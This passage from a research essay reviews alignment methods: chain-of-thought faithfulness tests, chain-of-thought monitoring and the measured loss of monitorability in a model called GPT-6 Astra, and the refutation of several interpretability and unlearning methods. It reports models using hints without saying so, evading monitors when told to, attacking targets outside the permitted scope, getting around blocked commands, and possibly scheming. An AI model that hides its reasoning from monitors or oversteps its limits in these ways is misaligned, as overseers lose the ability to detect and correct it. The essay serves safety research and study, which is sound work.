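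*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) questioned this reading, and an example shows why. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time without reasoning and 95% of the time with it. It must be right both times on at least 85% of questions, so its answer can change on at most 15%. A weaker model that goes from 40% to 80% must change its answer on at least 40% of questions. The weaker model looks more faithful, but the test may only have measured how much it needed the reasoning. Measuring that need is still useful, and it later became central to the argument for monitoring.

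### Counting how often models mention a hint

Turpin's models wrote out their reasoning because they were prompted to. In late 2024, developers began to release reasoning models, trained by reinforcement learning to think at length before answering. Since this training rewards reasoning that leads to right answers, these models' written reasoning might have been more faithful than that of Turpin's models.

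In spring 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked each multiple-choice question twice, once as it stood and once with a hint pointing to a particular answer. One kind of hint said that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, and another placed it in data attached to the question. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether the reasoning said so:

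faithfulness rate = switches where the reasoning mentions using the hint / all switches to the hinted answer

On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. The older models that Chen's team tested, which were not trained as reasoning models, did worse. The training seemed to have helped, but the reasoning still left out the hint most of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* also cites cases in which some reasoning models wrote that they saw no hints in the question and then used them.

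Some switches to the hinted answer happen by chance, and a model can't mention using a hint that it didn't use. Suppose a model randomly changes its answer on 9% of four-option questions. About a third of those changes, or 3% of questions, will land on the hinted answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer on 30% of questions when there is a hint, roughly one in ten of those switches is due to chance. Correcting for this would raise a 25% rate of mentioning the hint to only about 28%.

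A larger uncertainty comes from how mentions of a hint are judged. *Lie to Me* (2026) ran a hint test on 12 newer or open reasoning models, with a Claude Sonnet model as judge. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of the 10,276 cases where the hint influenced the answer, or 69.7%. Rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A second, two-stage judging procedure gave an average of 82.6% and reversed the order of two OLMo models. With Sonnet as judge, OLMo-3.1-32B-Think scored 81.0% and the smaller OLMo-3-7B-Think scored 56.9%, but under the two-stage procedure they scored 71.9% and 80.2%.

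DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% with the Sonnet judge, nearly twice its rate in Chen's test. The hints, questions and judges all differed, so a faithfulness rate depends on the test as well as the model. The higher average doesn't show that models became more honest between 2025 and 2026.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the whole approach, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A short text can't include everything that influenced an answer, and leaving something out is different from making it up. A student who checks a sum by looking at a neighbour's paper may still have done the sum as written. The objection is fair for many omissions, but less so when the reasoning defends an answer the model would not have given without the hint.

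### A warning sign instead of an explanation

Safety may not require a complete explanation of a model's answer. An explanation is faithful if it gives the real causes of an answer, while a warning sign only has to appear when a model misbehaves and rarely appear otherwise. If a coding agent writes that it will delete a failing test instead of fixing the program, a monitor can flag this even if the agent never explains why it preferred the shortcut. Conversely, a faithful account of a calculation is no use to a monitor that can't follow it.

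*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore treats monitorability as a more concrete alternative to faithfulness. It cites 2025 experiments by Emmons and colleagues, which found that on sufficiently difficult tasks a model has to reveal its reasoning, because writing it out is a necessary part of the computation. This explains why poor results on the hint tests don't rule out monitoring. Copying a hinted answer takes almost no thought, however hard the question is, and Chen's team found that models acknowledged the hint less often on harder questions. By contrast, a model that has to plan a complicated act of sabotage in writing leaves evidence.

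In July 2025, 41 researchers endorsed this more modest hope in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), whose subtitle calls it "a new and fragile opportunity". They came from competing companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and from the UK's AI Security Institute and several nonprofits. They included Roger, who had tested CCS against random probes, and Barnes, who had reported the problem of obfuscated arguments in debate. The researchers expected monitors to miss some misbehaviour and recommended using them alongside other safety methods.

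They called the opportunity fragile because nothing guarantees that models will keep reasoning in readable language. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* names two main threats. The first is that developers might change what training rewards. For example, rewarding reasoning for looking harmless could remove the warning signs from the reasoning without removing the behaviour they warn about. The second is that developers might adopt latent reasoning, in which a model does its intermediate thinking in activations rather than words.

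The same study offers an easy way to watch for such a loss, which is to have a language model score each chain of thought for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). These scores are proxies, and the biased explanations that Turpin's team collected might well have scored highly on both, because they were easy to read and led to the answers given.

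According to *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025), a developer would have to show two things before relying on the method. The first is that the model can't cause a catastrophe without writing out its reasoning, and the second is that a monitor can understand what it writes. Together they would form a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The roadmap said that researchers still needed ways to test both claims, and it assumed that the most advanced systems would keep resembling the language models of 2025.

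### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and lists this among the most important facts about the launch. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the evidence.

In the main tests, a model performs a task and a monitor answers a question about what it did. Some tests resemble Chen's: the researchers add a hint or make another change, and the monitor has to say whether it influenced the answer. Others ask which steps the model took to solve a problem, or whether it cheated on a programming task. Because the researchers know the right answer in each case, they can calculate

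g-mean² = (share of positive cases the monitor detects) × (share of negative cases it clears)

A monitor that detects 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no honest work, and one that guesses by coin toss scores 0.25.

OpenAI varied what the monitor could see:

| What the monitor sees besides the task | Astra's score compared with Sol's |
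|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning, with a narrower gap when the reasoning is long |
| Actions and final answers only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the gap came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter, more of them were empty or nearly so, and they often left out the evidence the monitor needed. In several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length. Sol was also the monitor, which may have made its own reasoning easier for it to interpret, but that can't explain the empty chains of thought.

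Astra scored lower than Sol in two tests even when its reasoning was as long. One test involved destructive actions, and the other used health questions with a patient's opinion as the added influence. The change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that seemed unrelated to the change, much as GPT-3.5's had in 2023. However, Astra's final answers in the health test mentioned the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did, so a monitor that read only the answers did better with Astra than with Sol.

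A higher score did not always mean more openness either. In one test of hidden wrongdoing, a monitor that saw only the models' actions caught Astra more often than Sol because Astra hid the violation less skilfully. OpenAI found no sign that Astra intended to hide less.

OpenAI also measured controllability, meaning how well a model can shape its chain of thought on request. Researchers take an ordinary exam question and add an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. The instruction is harmless, but a model that can't follow it probably can't disguise its reasoning either. Longer texts are harder to control, so the fairest comparison is between texts of similar length. For those of 750 to 1,250 tokens, the success rates were:

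| Model | Chains of thought that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

In one example, the models had to alternate capital and small letters while solving a physics problem. Much of GPT-5.5's reasoning was about whether to follow the instruction, and it then broke the rule. Sol switched from prose to mostly symbols. Astra followed the instruction from the beginning. All three solved the physics problem correctly.

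OpenAI does not yet know why controllability rose. It is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning through grading, and quite confident that architectural changes were not responsible. These were the two threats people had worried about most in 2025. The rise coincided with an increase in what Astra can do without writing any reasoning. OpenAI cites evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute suggesting that the tasks Astra can complete this way may have become about ten times longer, measured in human working time.

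When researchers instructed Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra can hide the reasoning it needs for a task in text about something else, so the danger may mostly involve tasks that need little reasoning. The company stresses that such findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol.

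### What the loss does to other evidence

Part of the evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol comes from a test in which OpenAI had both models continue 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra. OpenAI says it judged misalignment from the chain of thought, so if Astra's reasoning reveals less, the monitor may have missed more, and some of the apparent improvement could be measurement error.

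It is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Many serious violations, such as deleting somebody's data without permission, are visible in a model's actions. Astra also did better on tests that depend on what a model does. For example, after a safety check blocked a command, Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs and Astra in none.

A similar difficulty arises when a model may recognise that it is being tested. Astra's reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. After OpenAI removed the cases where either model's reasoning showed it, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But this check misses any suspicions the models did not write down.

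Written reasoning is still valuable. When the AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges, Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the permitted scope. Its reasoning showed that it had often considered the scope and gone ahead anyway, which investigators could hardly have learned from its actions alone. Astra also often considered that the environment might be simulated. The institute could not yet tell how much this influenced its actions, so how much the test proves depends partly on the old question of whether a model's written reasoning faithfully reflects what drives its behavior.

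### Claude Mythos 5.2 and the verdict that expires

Anthropic has reported a similar trend. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 is "much more capable" than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and gave this as one reason for the interpretability team's new priorities. This is a finding about ability and, unlike OpenAI's tests of Astra, doesn't show that monitors have already begun to miss misbehaviour. But it applies to more than a restricted research model, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Mythos and the generally available Fable are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

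The experiments of 2025 could still be right about the models they tested. The case for monitoring was that seriously harmful tasks are hard, that models can't do hard tasks without writing out their reasoning, and that monitors can read what they write. Whether the second claim is true depends on the model. Suppose a model can manage without written reasoning only on tasks that take a skilled person up to three minutes. It would have to write out its reasoning to carry out sabotage that would take that person ten minutes. If the next model's limit is 30 minutes, it could carry out the same sabotage without written reasoning. The earlier measurement would still be correct for the earlier model, but it would not be a reason to trust a monitor on the new one.

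A verdict based on controllability can change quickly. GPT-5.5 almost never managed to control a chain of thought of moderate length, and anyone who tested it could reasonably have been reassured. Two models later, the success rate was above 60%.

By contrast, the theorems about the CCS loss hold for any model. Most other findings in alignment depend partly on the model, and even an unfavourable verdict can stop holding for later ones. Turpin's experiments could not have shown how much a later model's written reasoning would reveal on a task too hard to do without writing. OpenAI is trying to find out whether it can reverse the rise in controllability, so the verdict may improve again. Developers have to repeat the measurements for every new model, and they need to retest a monitor that worked on Sol before relying on it for Astra.

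OpenAI expects that if future generations lose as much monitorability as Astra did, it will soon be much less confident that its current systems can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It has said that it will not accept losses beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. It is investigating alternatives, including monitors that read activations, which would have to pass the tests that earlier probes and sparse autoencoders often failed.

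### The four dates

| Event | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First hopeful publication | January 2022 | Wei and colleagues suggested that written steps could show how a model reached its answer |
| First public objection | May 2023 | Turpin and colleagues found explanations that left out what had swayed the answer |
| Decisive test | Spring 2025 | Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models usually did not mention the hints they used |
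| Change in what researchers do | July 2025 | Korbak and colleagues recommended written reasoning as an imperfect means of monitoring |
| Second downgrade | September 2026 | OpenAI reported that Astra was less monitorable than Sol |

The first four dates concern the hope that written reasoning would explain a model's answers. The narrower hope, that reading the reasoning would help developers monitor a model, has a much shorter history. Korbak and colleagues published it along with the main objection, and OpenAI's measurements of Astra followed 14 months later. Developers still use the method. OpenAI extended its monitoring to all outside use of Astra that involves tools, where it covers the model's actions as well as its reasoning.

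## How long the reversals took and what exposed the problems

The decisive tests came between four months and more than three years after each method's first hopeful publication. Written reasoning has two rows in the table below, one for each hope researchers had for it.

| Method | First hopeful publication | First public objection | Decisive test | Change in what researchers do | Months from hope to decisive test | What exposed the problem | Who exposed it | Outcome |
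|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast-consistent search | Dec 2022 | Dec 2022 | Dec 2023 | Dec 2023 | 12 | A proof that the loss fits any feature, and planted distractions | Google DeepMind | Explanation refuted; contrast pairs still useful |
| Sparse autoencoders | Oct 2023 | Jul 2024 | Mar 2025 | Mar 2025 | 17 | Simple baselines | Google DeepMind, drawing on other groups' results | Narrower use, mainly to search for the unexpected |
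| Adversarial training for rare failures | May 2022 | May 2022 or soon after | Sep 2022 | Aug 2022 | 4 | Another attack by a person, and a rescoring of old attacks | Redwood Research, which had run the project | Claim withdrawn; approach still open |
| Debate | May 2018 | 2018 or soon after | Dec 2020 | Dec 2020 | 31 | Trials with human debaters | OpenAI, including one of debate's inventors | Partly restored from 2025 |
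| Machine unlearning | Mar 2024 | Aug 2024 | Oct 2024 | Aug 2025 | 7 | Retraining on other facts, which separates removal from concealment | Deeb and Roger | Mostly hides knowledge; may still help as one safeguard |
| Written reasoning as explanation | Jan 2022 | May 2023 | Spring 2025 | Jul 2025 | About 39 | Planted hints, tried on newer models | Anthropic | Narrowed to monitoring |
| Written reasoning as monitoring | Jul 2025 | Jul 2025 | Sep 2026 | Still in use | 14 | A newer model | OpenAI | Needs new measurements for every model |

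The median delay is 14 months, but other choices of date are reasonable. The CCS delay would be five months if the comparison with PCA settled the question. Counting from September 2023, when Cunningham and colleagues published their SAE results, would lengthen the SAE delay by a month.

Objections usually came early. Excluding monitoring, the delays add up to about 110 months, of which about 30 came before the first public objections, assuming that the first doubts about debate followed soon after the proposal. Most of the time passed between an objection and a test strong enough to change researchers' minds. For example, Huben was largely right about CCS in its first month but had no experiment showing that the problem occurred in practice.

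The people who ran the decisive tests often had a stake in the method they were testing. The Google DeepMind teams had tried to build a deception detector with CCS and had released a large collection of SAEs. Redwood corrected itself, and Christiano helped propose debate and later report its main weakness. This reflects well on them, but it also suggests that few people do this work. Rohin Shah was an author of both the CCS critique and the SAE report, and Roger tested CCS against random probes before helping to design the unlearning test. If a few researchers had chosen other projects, some of these reversals might have taken much longer.

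None of the problems were exposed by a failure in real use. The closest case is Google DeepMind's unsuccessful attempt to turn CCS into a working detector, which was still research. Most of these methods were not in use as safeguards at the time, so they could not fail in public. Even when a method is in use, as monitoring of written reasoning is, a failure may go unnoticed, because a monitor that misses a deception raises no alert, just as it would if there were no deception.

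### What the tests would have cost in the first month

The proof about CCS required no experiments, so someone could have written it on the day the CCS paper appeared. Asking what besides the intended result would get a perfect score also reveals weaknesses in other methods. The unlearning loss can reach zero whether the knowledge is gone from the model or only hidden, and natural language autoencoders can get high rewards for false descriptions.

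*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this problem non-identifiability, meaning that several incompatible explanations fit the observations equally well. The paper distinguishes it from ordinary estimation error. Testing a probe on 10,000 questions instead of 100 gives a more precise estimate of its accuracy. But when a truth detector and a detector of Alice's opinion both have zero loss, more questions of the same kind won't show which one the researcher has found.

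Simple baselines also took little compute. Burns and colleagues had already published the PCA results that made the CCS loss look unnecessary. Smith and colleagues describe linear probes as very effective and light on compute, so the compute-heavy part of their comparison was training the SAEs. Companies with SAEs for their own chat models could have run a similar test in mid-2024. Most outsiders had to wait until Google released Gemma Scope that August, and Kantamneni and colleagues published their comparison six months later. Much of the 17-month delay therefore passed before most outsiders had suitable SAEs to test.

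Farquhar and colleagues planted a distraction by changing only the prompt, then trained new probes. One of their models came from the original CCS experiments, so this test was also possible in the first month. The hint tests on written reasoning also add an influence that the researchers control. This provides a ground truth that ordinary data lacks, which is probably why planted influences were useful in cases as different as CCS and Astra.

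Testing whether unlearning had removed knowledge or only hidden it required more ingenuity than computing power. Open models similar to the one Deeb and Roger used existed when Li and colleagues published their unlearning method, but someone had to think of retraining on unrelated facts. Redwood's checks were simpler. One researcher found a blatant failure in about 40 minutes with software the team already had, and the rescoring used existing attacks.

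Human trials of debate necessarily took longer, because the debaters had to discover dishonest tactics and the researchers had to change the rules and try again. A theorist could have written down the example with prime numbers in 2018, but it would not have shown how easily people can construct similar arguments in ordinary language.

Some tests could not have been run earlier. Chen's team studied reasoning models, which developers began to release only in late 2024, so most of the 39-month delay was spent waiting for models to test. Similarly, nobody could measure Astra in July 2025.

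Researchers could therefore have exposed the problems with CCS and Redwood's classifier in the first month, and probably those with unlearning. The right test is easier to pick in hindsight, but simple baselines, random baselines and planted distractions are not specific to one method, so researchers can try them before they know what is wrong.

### The random-baseline test since 2018

The test dates from October 2018, when Adebayo and colleagues applied it to saliency maps, the pictures meant to show what drove an image network's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, they randomised a trained network layer by layer, starting at the output. In a second experiment, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels.

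Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the randomisation test. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps barely changed no matter how much of the network the researchers randomised. An edge detector, which finds outlines without any network or training, produced strikingly similar pictures.

Other methods gave a mixed result that shows how the eye can be fooled. One of them multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient, which measures how much that pixel affects the output. Take four pixels with the values 0, 0, 1 and 1, where the zeros are black background and the ones belong to a handwritten digit:

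trained network: (0, 0, 1, 1) × (3, −2, 4, 5) = (0, 0, 4, 5)

random network: (0, 0, 1, 1) × (1, 6, −3, 2) = (0, 0, −3, 2)

Both maps look sensible because they leave the background blank and highlight the digit, but the digit's shape comes from the image, not from anything the network learned. A numerical comparison that included the signs of the values exposed the difference between the maps, while one that ignored the signs could miss it.

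Adebayo and colleagues said their tests were easy to run and applied to any explanation method, but researchers were slow to apply the idea to other methods. Roger's comparison of CCS with random probes came more than four years later, although it required almost no resources.

Bricken and colleagues did run the test on SAEs at the beginning, using their one-layer model, and the method passed. In January 2025, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* applied the test to language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each feature was scored by how well a language model, given a description of the feature, could judge whether the right words were marked in a text. Features from randomised versions of the smallest models got relatively low scores, as Bricken's result would suggest, but those from randomised versions of the largest models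 scored about as well as features from the trained ones.

The study also included a control that replaced the numbers representing each word with new random numbers every time the word appeared. Scores fell to near chance, so the test could detect a complete lack of structure. The randomised models may have scored highly because text itself contains sparse patterns, which a random network largely preserves. If so, an SAE could find readable features that depend little on the model's training.

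But in the random models, a typical feature in any layer responded to one or a few particular tokens, while in the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. The SAEs probably captured something the trained models had learned, but the usual interpretability score could not detect it.

In a later test, Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE instead of the language model. Training each SAE took about 12 hours on one graphics processor, so comparing a normal SAE with the three restricted versions would take about two days, which is short enough to do routinely.

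*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends choosing the random baseline to suit the claim. If a probe still works after a researcher randomises everything in the model except the numbers that represent individual words, it may be reading information that was already in the words. Comparing a model with a partly trained version of itself could show when a feature appeared during training. Bricken's experience suggests that researchers need to repeat a random-baseline test when they move to larger models.

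### Why enthusiasm outran the evidence

Early success often meant improvement on a proxy measure. Subhash and Josh write that relatively few studies had rigorously compared SAEs with standard methods, and that most had relied on measures such as reconstruction error. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, each promising practical result came from a detailed study of a single example, such as removing bias from a classifier, and the baselines varied in quality. A researcher could read several of these papers and reasonably conclude that SAEs were becoming useful, without learning how often they beat methods that needed fewer resources.

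An appealing explanation can have the same effect. One researcher, looking back at CCS, said most of their hope had come from the idea of writing properties of truth into the loss. The accuracies alone would have been less exciting, especially compared with PCA's.

A method that will probably fail can still deserve a lot of work if success would be valuable enough. Smith and colleagues thought the field's large investment in SAEs was most justified by the hope that SAEs could transform the rest of interpretability. But it is a mistake to treat the size of the possible benefit as evidence that a method works.

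The alignment researcher John Wentworth offered a harsher explanation in *The Field of AI Alignment* in December 2024. He compares most alignment researchers to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because he can see there. In his example, one newcomer spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, learns why it is hard, realises that she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance. Another works on debate and has some small but tangible results, so he continues and his funders keep paying him, even though it is hard to measure whether his work makes a catastrophe less likely. If this happens often enough, the field fills up with people working on easy problems.

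Wentworth thinks psychology makes this worse. A researcher may notice a central difficulty, such as an AI's ability to tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. If she sees no way to begin, she turns to an easier version of the problem and justifies the switch afterwards. He also suspects that AI companies favour whichever theory of safety lets them keep building. As a remedy, he would recruit people with roughly the technical ability of a physics postdoc and let them form a largely separate community.

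His argument explains how a field could go wrong, but he assumes that this one has. He also concedes that the same selection would occur if the easy problems happened to be the right ones.

The reversals only partly fit Wentworth's account. SAEs fit it best, because researchers could report better reconstruction for more than a year while few checked whether it made the tools more useful. But CCS was an attempt to elicit latent knowledge, which is his example of a hard problem, and dozens of people wanted to join in. Debate is his example of an easy problem, yet researchers who worked on it found a fundamental obstacle and published it. A visible result seems to attract people whether the underlying problem is easy or hard.

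Critics replied that solving manageable problems one after another is a sensible way to build a young science. One of Wentworth's defenders accepted much of this but thought alignment was an exception, because time is short and the solution depends on aspects of minds that nobody has thought of yet. Another critic pointed out that people can also be drawn to theory because speculating about ideal agents is more fun than running experiments, so the field's shift towards experiments could be a response to evidence rather than a retreat from difficulty.

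The table partly supports the critics. Researchers working on manageable problems found their own mistakes, and in five of the seven cases they did so in less than a year and a half. This is evidence that the field can correct itself, but discovering that a method fails doesn't necessarily bring researchers closer to a working one.

### The errors nobody has found

The table includes only mistakes that somebody caught, so we can't use its delays to estimate how long a typical mistake lasts. Suppose a third of flawed methods take one year to expose, a third take three years and a third take ten. Among flawed methods published four years ago, only the first two groups would have been exposed by now. Their average delay would be two years, while the average for all three groups is about 4.7 years.

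This bias is stronger for recent methods. By December 2026, researchers had had 103 months to find a mistake about debate, but only 17 to find one about monitoring written reasoning. The later rows would tend to show shorter delays even if researchers were no faster at finding mistakes than before. There is also a bias in the other direction, because a method that fails within a few weeks rarely becomes well known enough for anyone to document it.

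No one has counted the alignment methods that held up, such as the ordinary linear probe, which did very well in Google DeepMind's test. Six reversals would be alarming if researchers had seriously tested eight methods, but much less so if they had tested 200.

A downgrade can also be a mistake. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, an essay by an interpretability researcher, describes how colleagues who were excited about SAEs in 2024 later said they didn't work, and calls this an overcorrection. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues try to reconcile the conflicting results by arguing that SAEs may be less effective for detecting or changing concepts researchers already know, but are especially powerful for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. This fits the failures at probing and steering and the successes at auditing, although text search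 was sometimes enough for the audits.

Unfair downgrades may take longer to correct than unfair praise. Four and a half years passed between the report on obfuscated arguments and the protocol that partly restored debate, longer than any delay in the table. This is only one example, but researchers have less reason to retest a method once most of them have stopped working on it.

### What medicine can count

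Medical researchers have counted the established practices that passed a test as well as those that failed. *A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) reviewed all 2,044 original articles that one leading journal published between 2001 and 2010. Of these, 363 tested an established medical practice. The practice was no better than a lesser treatment in 146 (40.2%), better in 138 (38.0%), and the results were inconclusive in the other 79.

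The 40% figure can't be read as the share of all medical practices that are useless, because researchers may be more likely to test a practice they already doubt, and editors choose which results to publish. The share also depends on how reversals are counted. Herrera-Perez and colleagues looked only at randomised trials in three journals, and excluded 19 apparent reversals that later reviews had contradicted. Their figure is 13% of all the trials, but it would be about 24% of the 1,644 that tested an established practice.

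Alignment has no equivalent, mainly because it has few established practices and no large collection of studies that retest them. By Prasad's definitions, some of the cases here would not be reversals. CCS and SAE probes were new methods that failed to show a clear advantage over existing ones. Prasad and colleagues call this result "back to the drawing board" and found 165 examples among 981 articles on new practices.

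Outcomes are also harder to compare in alignment than in medicine, because alignment researchers usually have to rely on proxies that differ from one method to the next, while doctors can count deaths. A medical trial from 2005 may still be a good guide to treating patients today because human bodies have hardly changed, but an earlier measurement of controllability became obsolete within two generations of OpenAI's models.

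Alignment researchers seem to act faster than doctors once a problem is clear. In every row where they changed course, they did so within ten months of the decisive test. Doctors often give up an established practice slowly and reluctantly, according to Herrera-Perez and colleagues. Alignment methods may be easier to abandon because few people depend on them yet. A method could become much harder to give up if companies come to rely on it to release their products.

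Medicine also gets more of its corrections from outside industry. Herrera-Perez and colleagues found that 64% of the studies behind the reversals they identified had only non-industry funding, and 9% had only industry funding. In alignment, at least five of the seven decisive tests came from researchers at AI companies. These companies have the computing power and the most capable models, but outsiders can't always repeat their work. Farquhar and colleagues got their strongest results against CCS on Chinchilla, which Google has not released. When Laurito and colleagues failed to reproduce one of those results on three other models, outsiders could not check whether the choice of model was the reason.

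## What the record implies for alignment research done by AI agents

Few people do the testing that exposes flawed alignment methods. If AI agents could do alignment research, there could be much more of it, and it could go faster. Bowkis and colleagues describe a common version of this plan:

1. Developers build agents that can write code and run experiments, and confirm that the agents are not scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden objective.
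2. The agents and human researchers study a more capable successor and estimate how likely it is to be scheming.
3. If the estimate is low enough, developers deploy the successor, which then helps to assess the generation after it.

With each generation of AI agents, people do less of the alignment research, until they mainly review results and allocate resources. This approach therefore depends on being able to tell good research from bad. If developers deploy a misaligned agent because of a mistaken assessment, that agent will help to judge its successor.

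Bowkis and colleagues worry about honest mistakes that look like successes. They leave aside the danger that agents might sabotage the research. They also leave aside the possibility that nobody finds a way to align the next generation, because in that case developers would at least know that they had failed.

### Why mistakes by agents might be harder to find

Some research tasks are crisp, such as proving a theorem, because experts agree on what counts as success. Others are fuzzy, such as deciding what an experiment implies. Fuzzy tasks can still be easy to check. Most people can recognise a bus in a photograph, although few could write a rule for doing so. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, such as estimating how much a proxy reveals about alignment. Agents trained on such judgements will learn the same mistakes.

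They give five reasons why people might find agents' mistakes harder to spot than their own:

- Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain are mostly ones people don't notice.
- Agents make mistakes that people don't expect. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test what the researchers are looking for.
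- Agents with the same weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes.
- Agents can produce so much research that people have to review it in a hurry and lose track of how the results depend on one another.
- Safety arguments about very capable AI may use concepts that people can't follow.

The first of these also applies to people, though less strongly, since a scientist's career depends on convincing colleagues. The last is still a prediction, because people could understand the agents' methods in the experiments with AI researchers published so far.

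### Ten papers that share one assumption

Even if every paper is sound, people can go wrong when they combine them. Suppose that before any research there is a 50% chance that a new agent is scheming. Ten papers each describe a test that catches a scheming agent two times out of three and never accuses an innocent one. The agent passes all ten. If the tests are independent, a scheming agent would manage this with a probability of (1/3)¹⁰, or about one in 59,000, and the chance that the agent is scheming falls to

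(1/59,049) / (1 + 1/59,049) ≈ 0.002%

Now suppose that all ten tests work only if a scheming agent reveals its plans in its written reasoning, and that there is a 10% chance it doesn't. A scheming agent would then pass all ten with a probability of

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/3)¹⁰ ≈ 0.1

and the chance that the agent is scheming is 0.1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 9%. That is more than 5,000 times the first estimate.

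| Evidence | Chance that the agent is scheming |
|---|---|
| No papers | 50% |
| Ten papers, treated as independent | 0.002% |
| Ten papers with a shared assumption that has a 10% chance of being false | 9.1% |
| A hundred such papers | 9.1% |
| Ten such papers and one that doesn't need the assumption | 3.2% |
| Ten papers whose shared assumption is false | 50% |

If the assumption is false, the ten papers provide no evidence, even if each describes its experiment accurately. Adding ninety more papers that share the assumption would not reduce the risk, but adding one that avoids it would cut the risk by almost two thirds.

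In this example we know what the papers have in common, but Bowkis and colleagues expect many shared assumptions to go unnoticed. They also point out that a group of papers can depend on one another even if no two of them are correlated. Reading only the most important papers would simplify the problem, but someone would have to trust the agent that selected them. Debate doesn't yet solve the problem either. Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, who helped invent debate, conclude that existing debate protocols cannot properly recombine uncertain claims whose errors are correlated.

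### Whether corrections would come in time

The reversals support part of this argument. Experts repeatedly misjudged what results implied, and they also shared assumptions, such as the belief that better reconstruction made sparse autoencoders more useful. When OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning revealed less than its predecessor's, every safety result that relied on reading that reasoning became weaker at once.

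People had time to find these errors. Bowkis and colleagues compare alignment with physics, where most nineteenth-century scientists believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether. Experiments in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905 ended that belief, and the long delay did no great harm. Similarly, almost nothing depended on contrast-consistent search (CCS) during the year before researchers refuted the explanation for its success. If developers had relied on CCS to approve a new agent, the refutation could have come too late.

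The record also gives some reason to hope that agents could shorten the long wait between an objection and a convincing test, because running a random baseline or a well-tuned simple method is the kind of work they already do. But people made all the mistakes in this record and other people found them, so we can't use it to estimate how often reviewers would miss an agent's mistakes.

### Carlsmith's case for empirical research

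The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in his essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025). He worries that AI will speed up the development of more capable systems while safety research is still limited by a few slow humans, so he wants to automate safety research too. He thinks whether that is possible depends on how people can evaluate the automated research.

In some research, people can measure progress with a single number. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, such as biology, people also have to interpret results, but they can test their interpretations with further experiments. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, they can only think and argue, and they have a much weaker record of reaching agreement.

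Carlsmith thinks much of alignment research is normal science. It has advantages over biology, because experiments run at the speed of computers and researchers can examine and change anything inside a model. He would automate this empirical work first and use large amounts of it to develop better ways of checking conceptual work. He also expects companies to spend heavily on the evaluation problem, since they need to solve it to automate other sciences.

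A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* objected that normal science also depends on conceptual thinking. The commenter looked up how quickly nerve cells reabsorb certain chemical messengers and found two very different answers, about 1 and 10 milliseconds. Repeating the experiments would only have confirmed both numbers. The commenter attributed the difference to a false assumption about what one of the experiments measured, and expected some alignment experiments to have the same problem.

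Carlsmith replied that people could probably test this explanation once somebody had thought of it. The commenter answered that people can usually check an AI's claim that a paper is missing something, but they can't check its claim that nothing is missing.

Huben's objection to Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) came from reasoning alone, and later experiments supported it. An agent that only measured the accuracy of CCS on more datasets might never have raised the objection.

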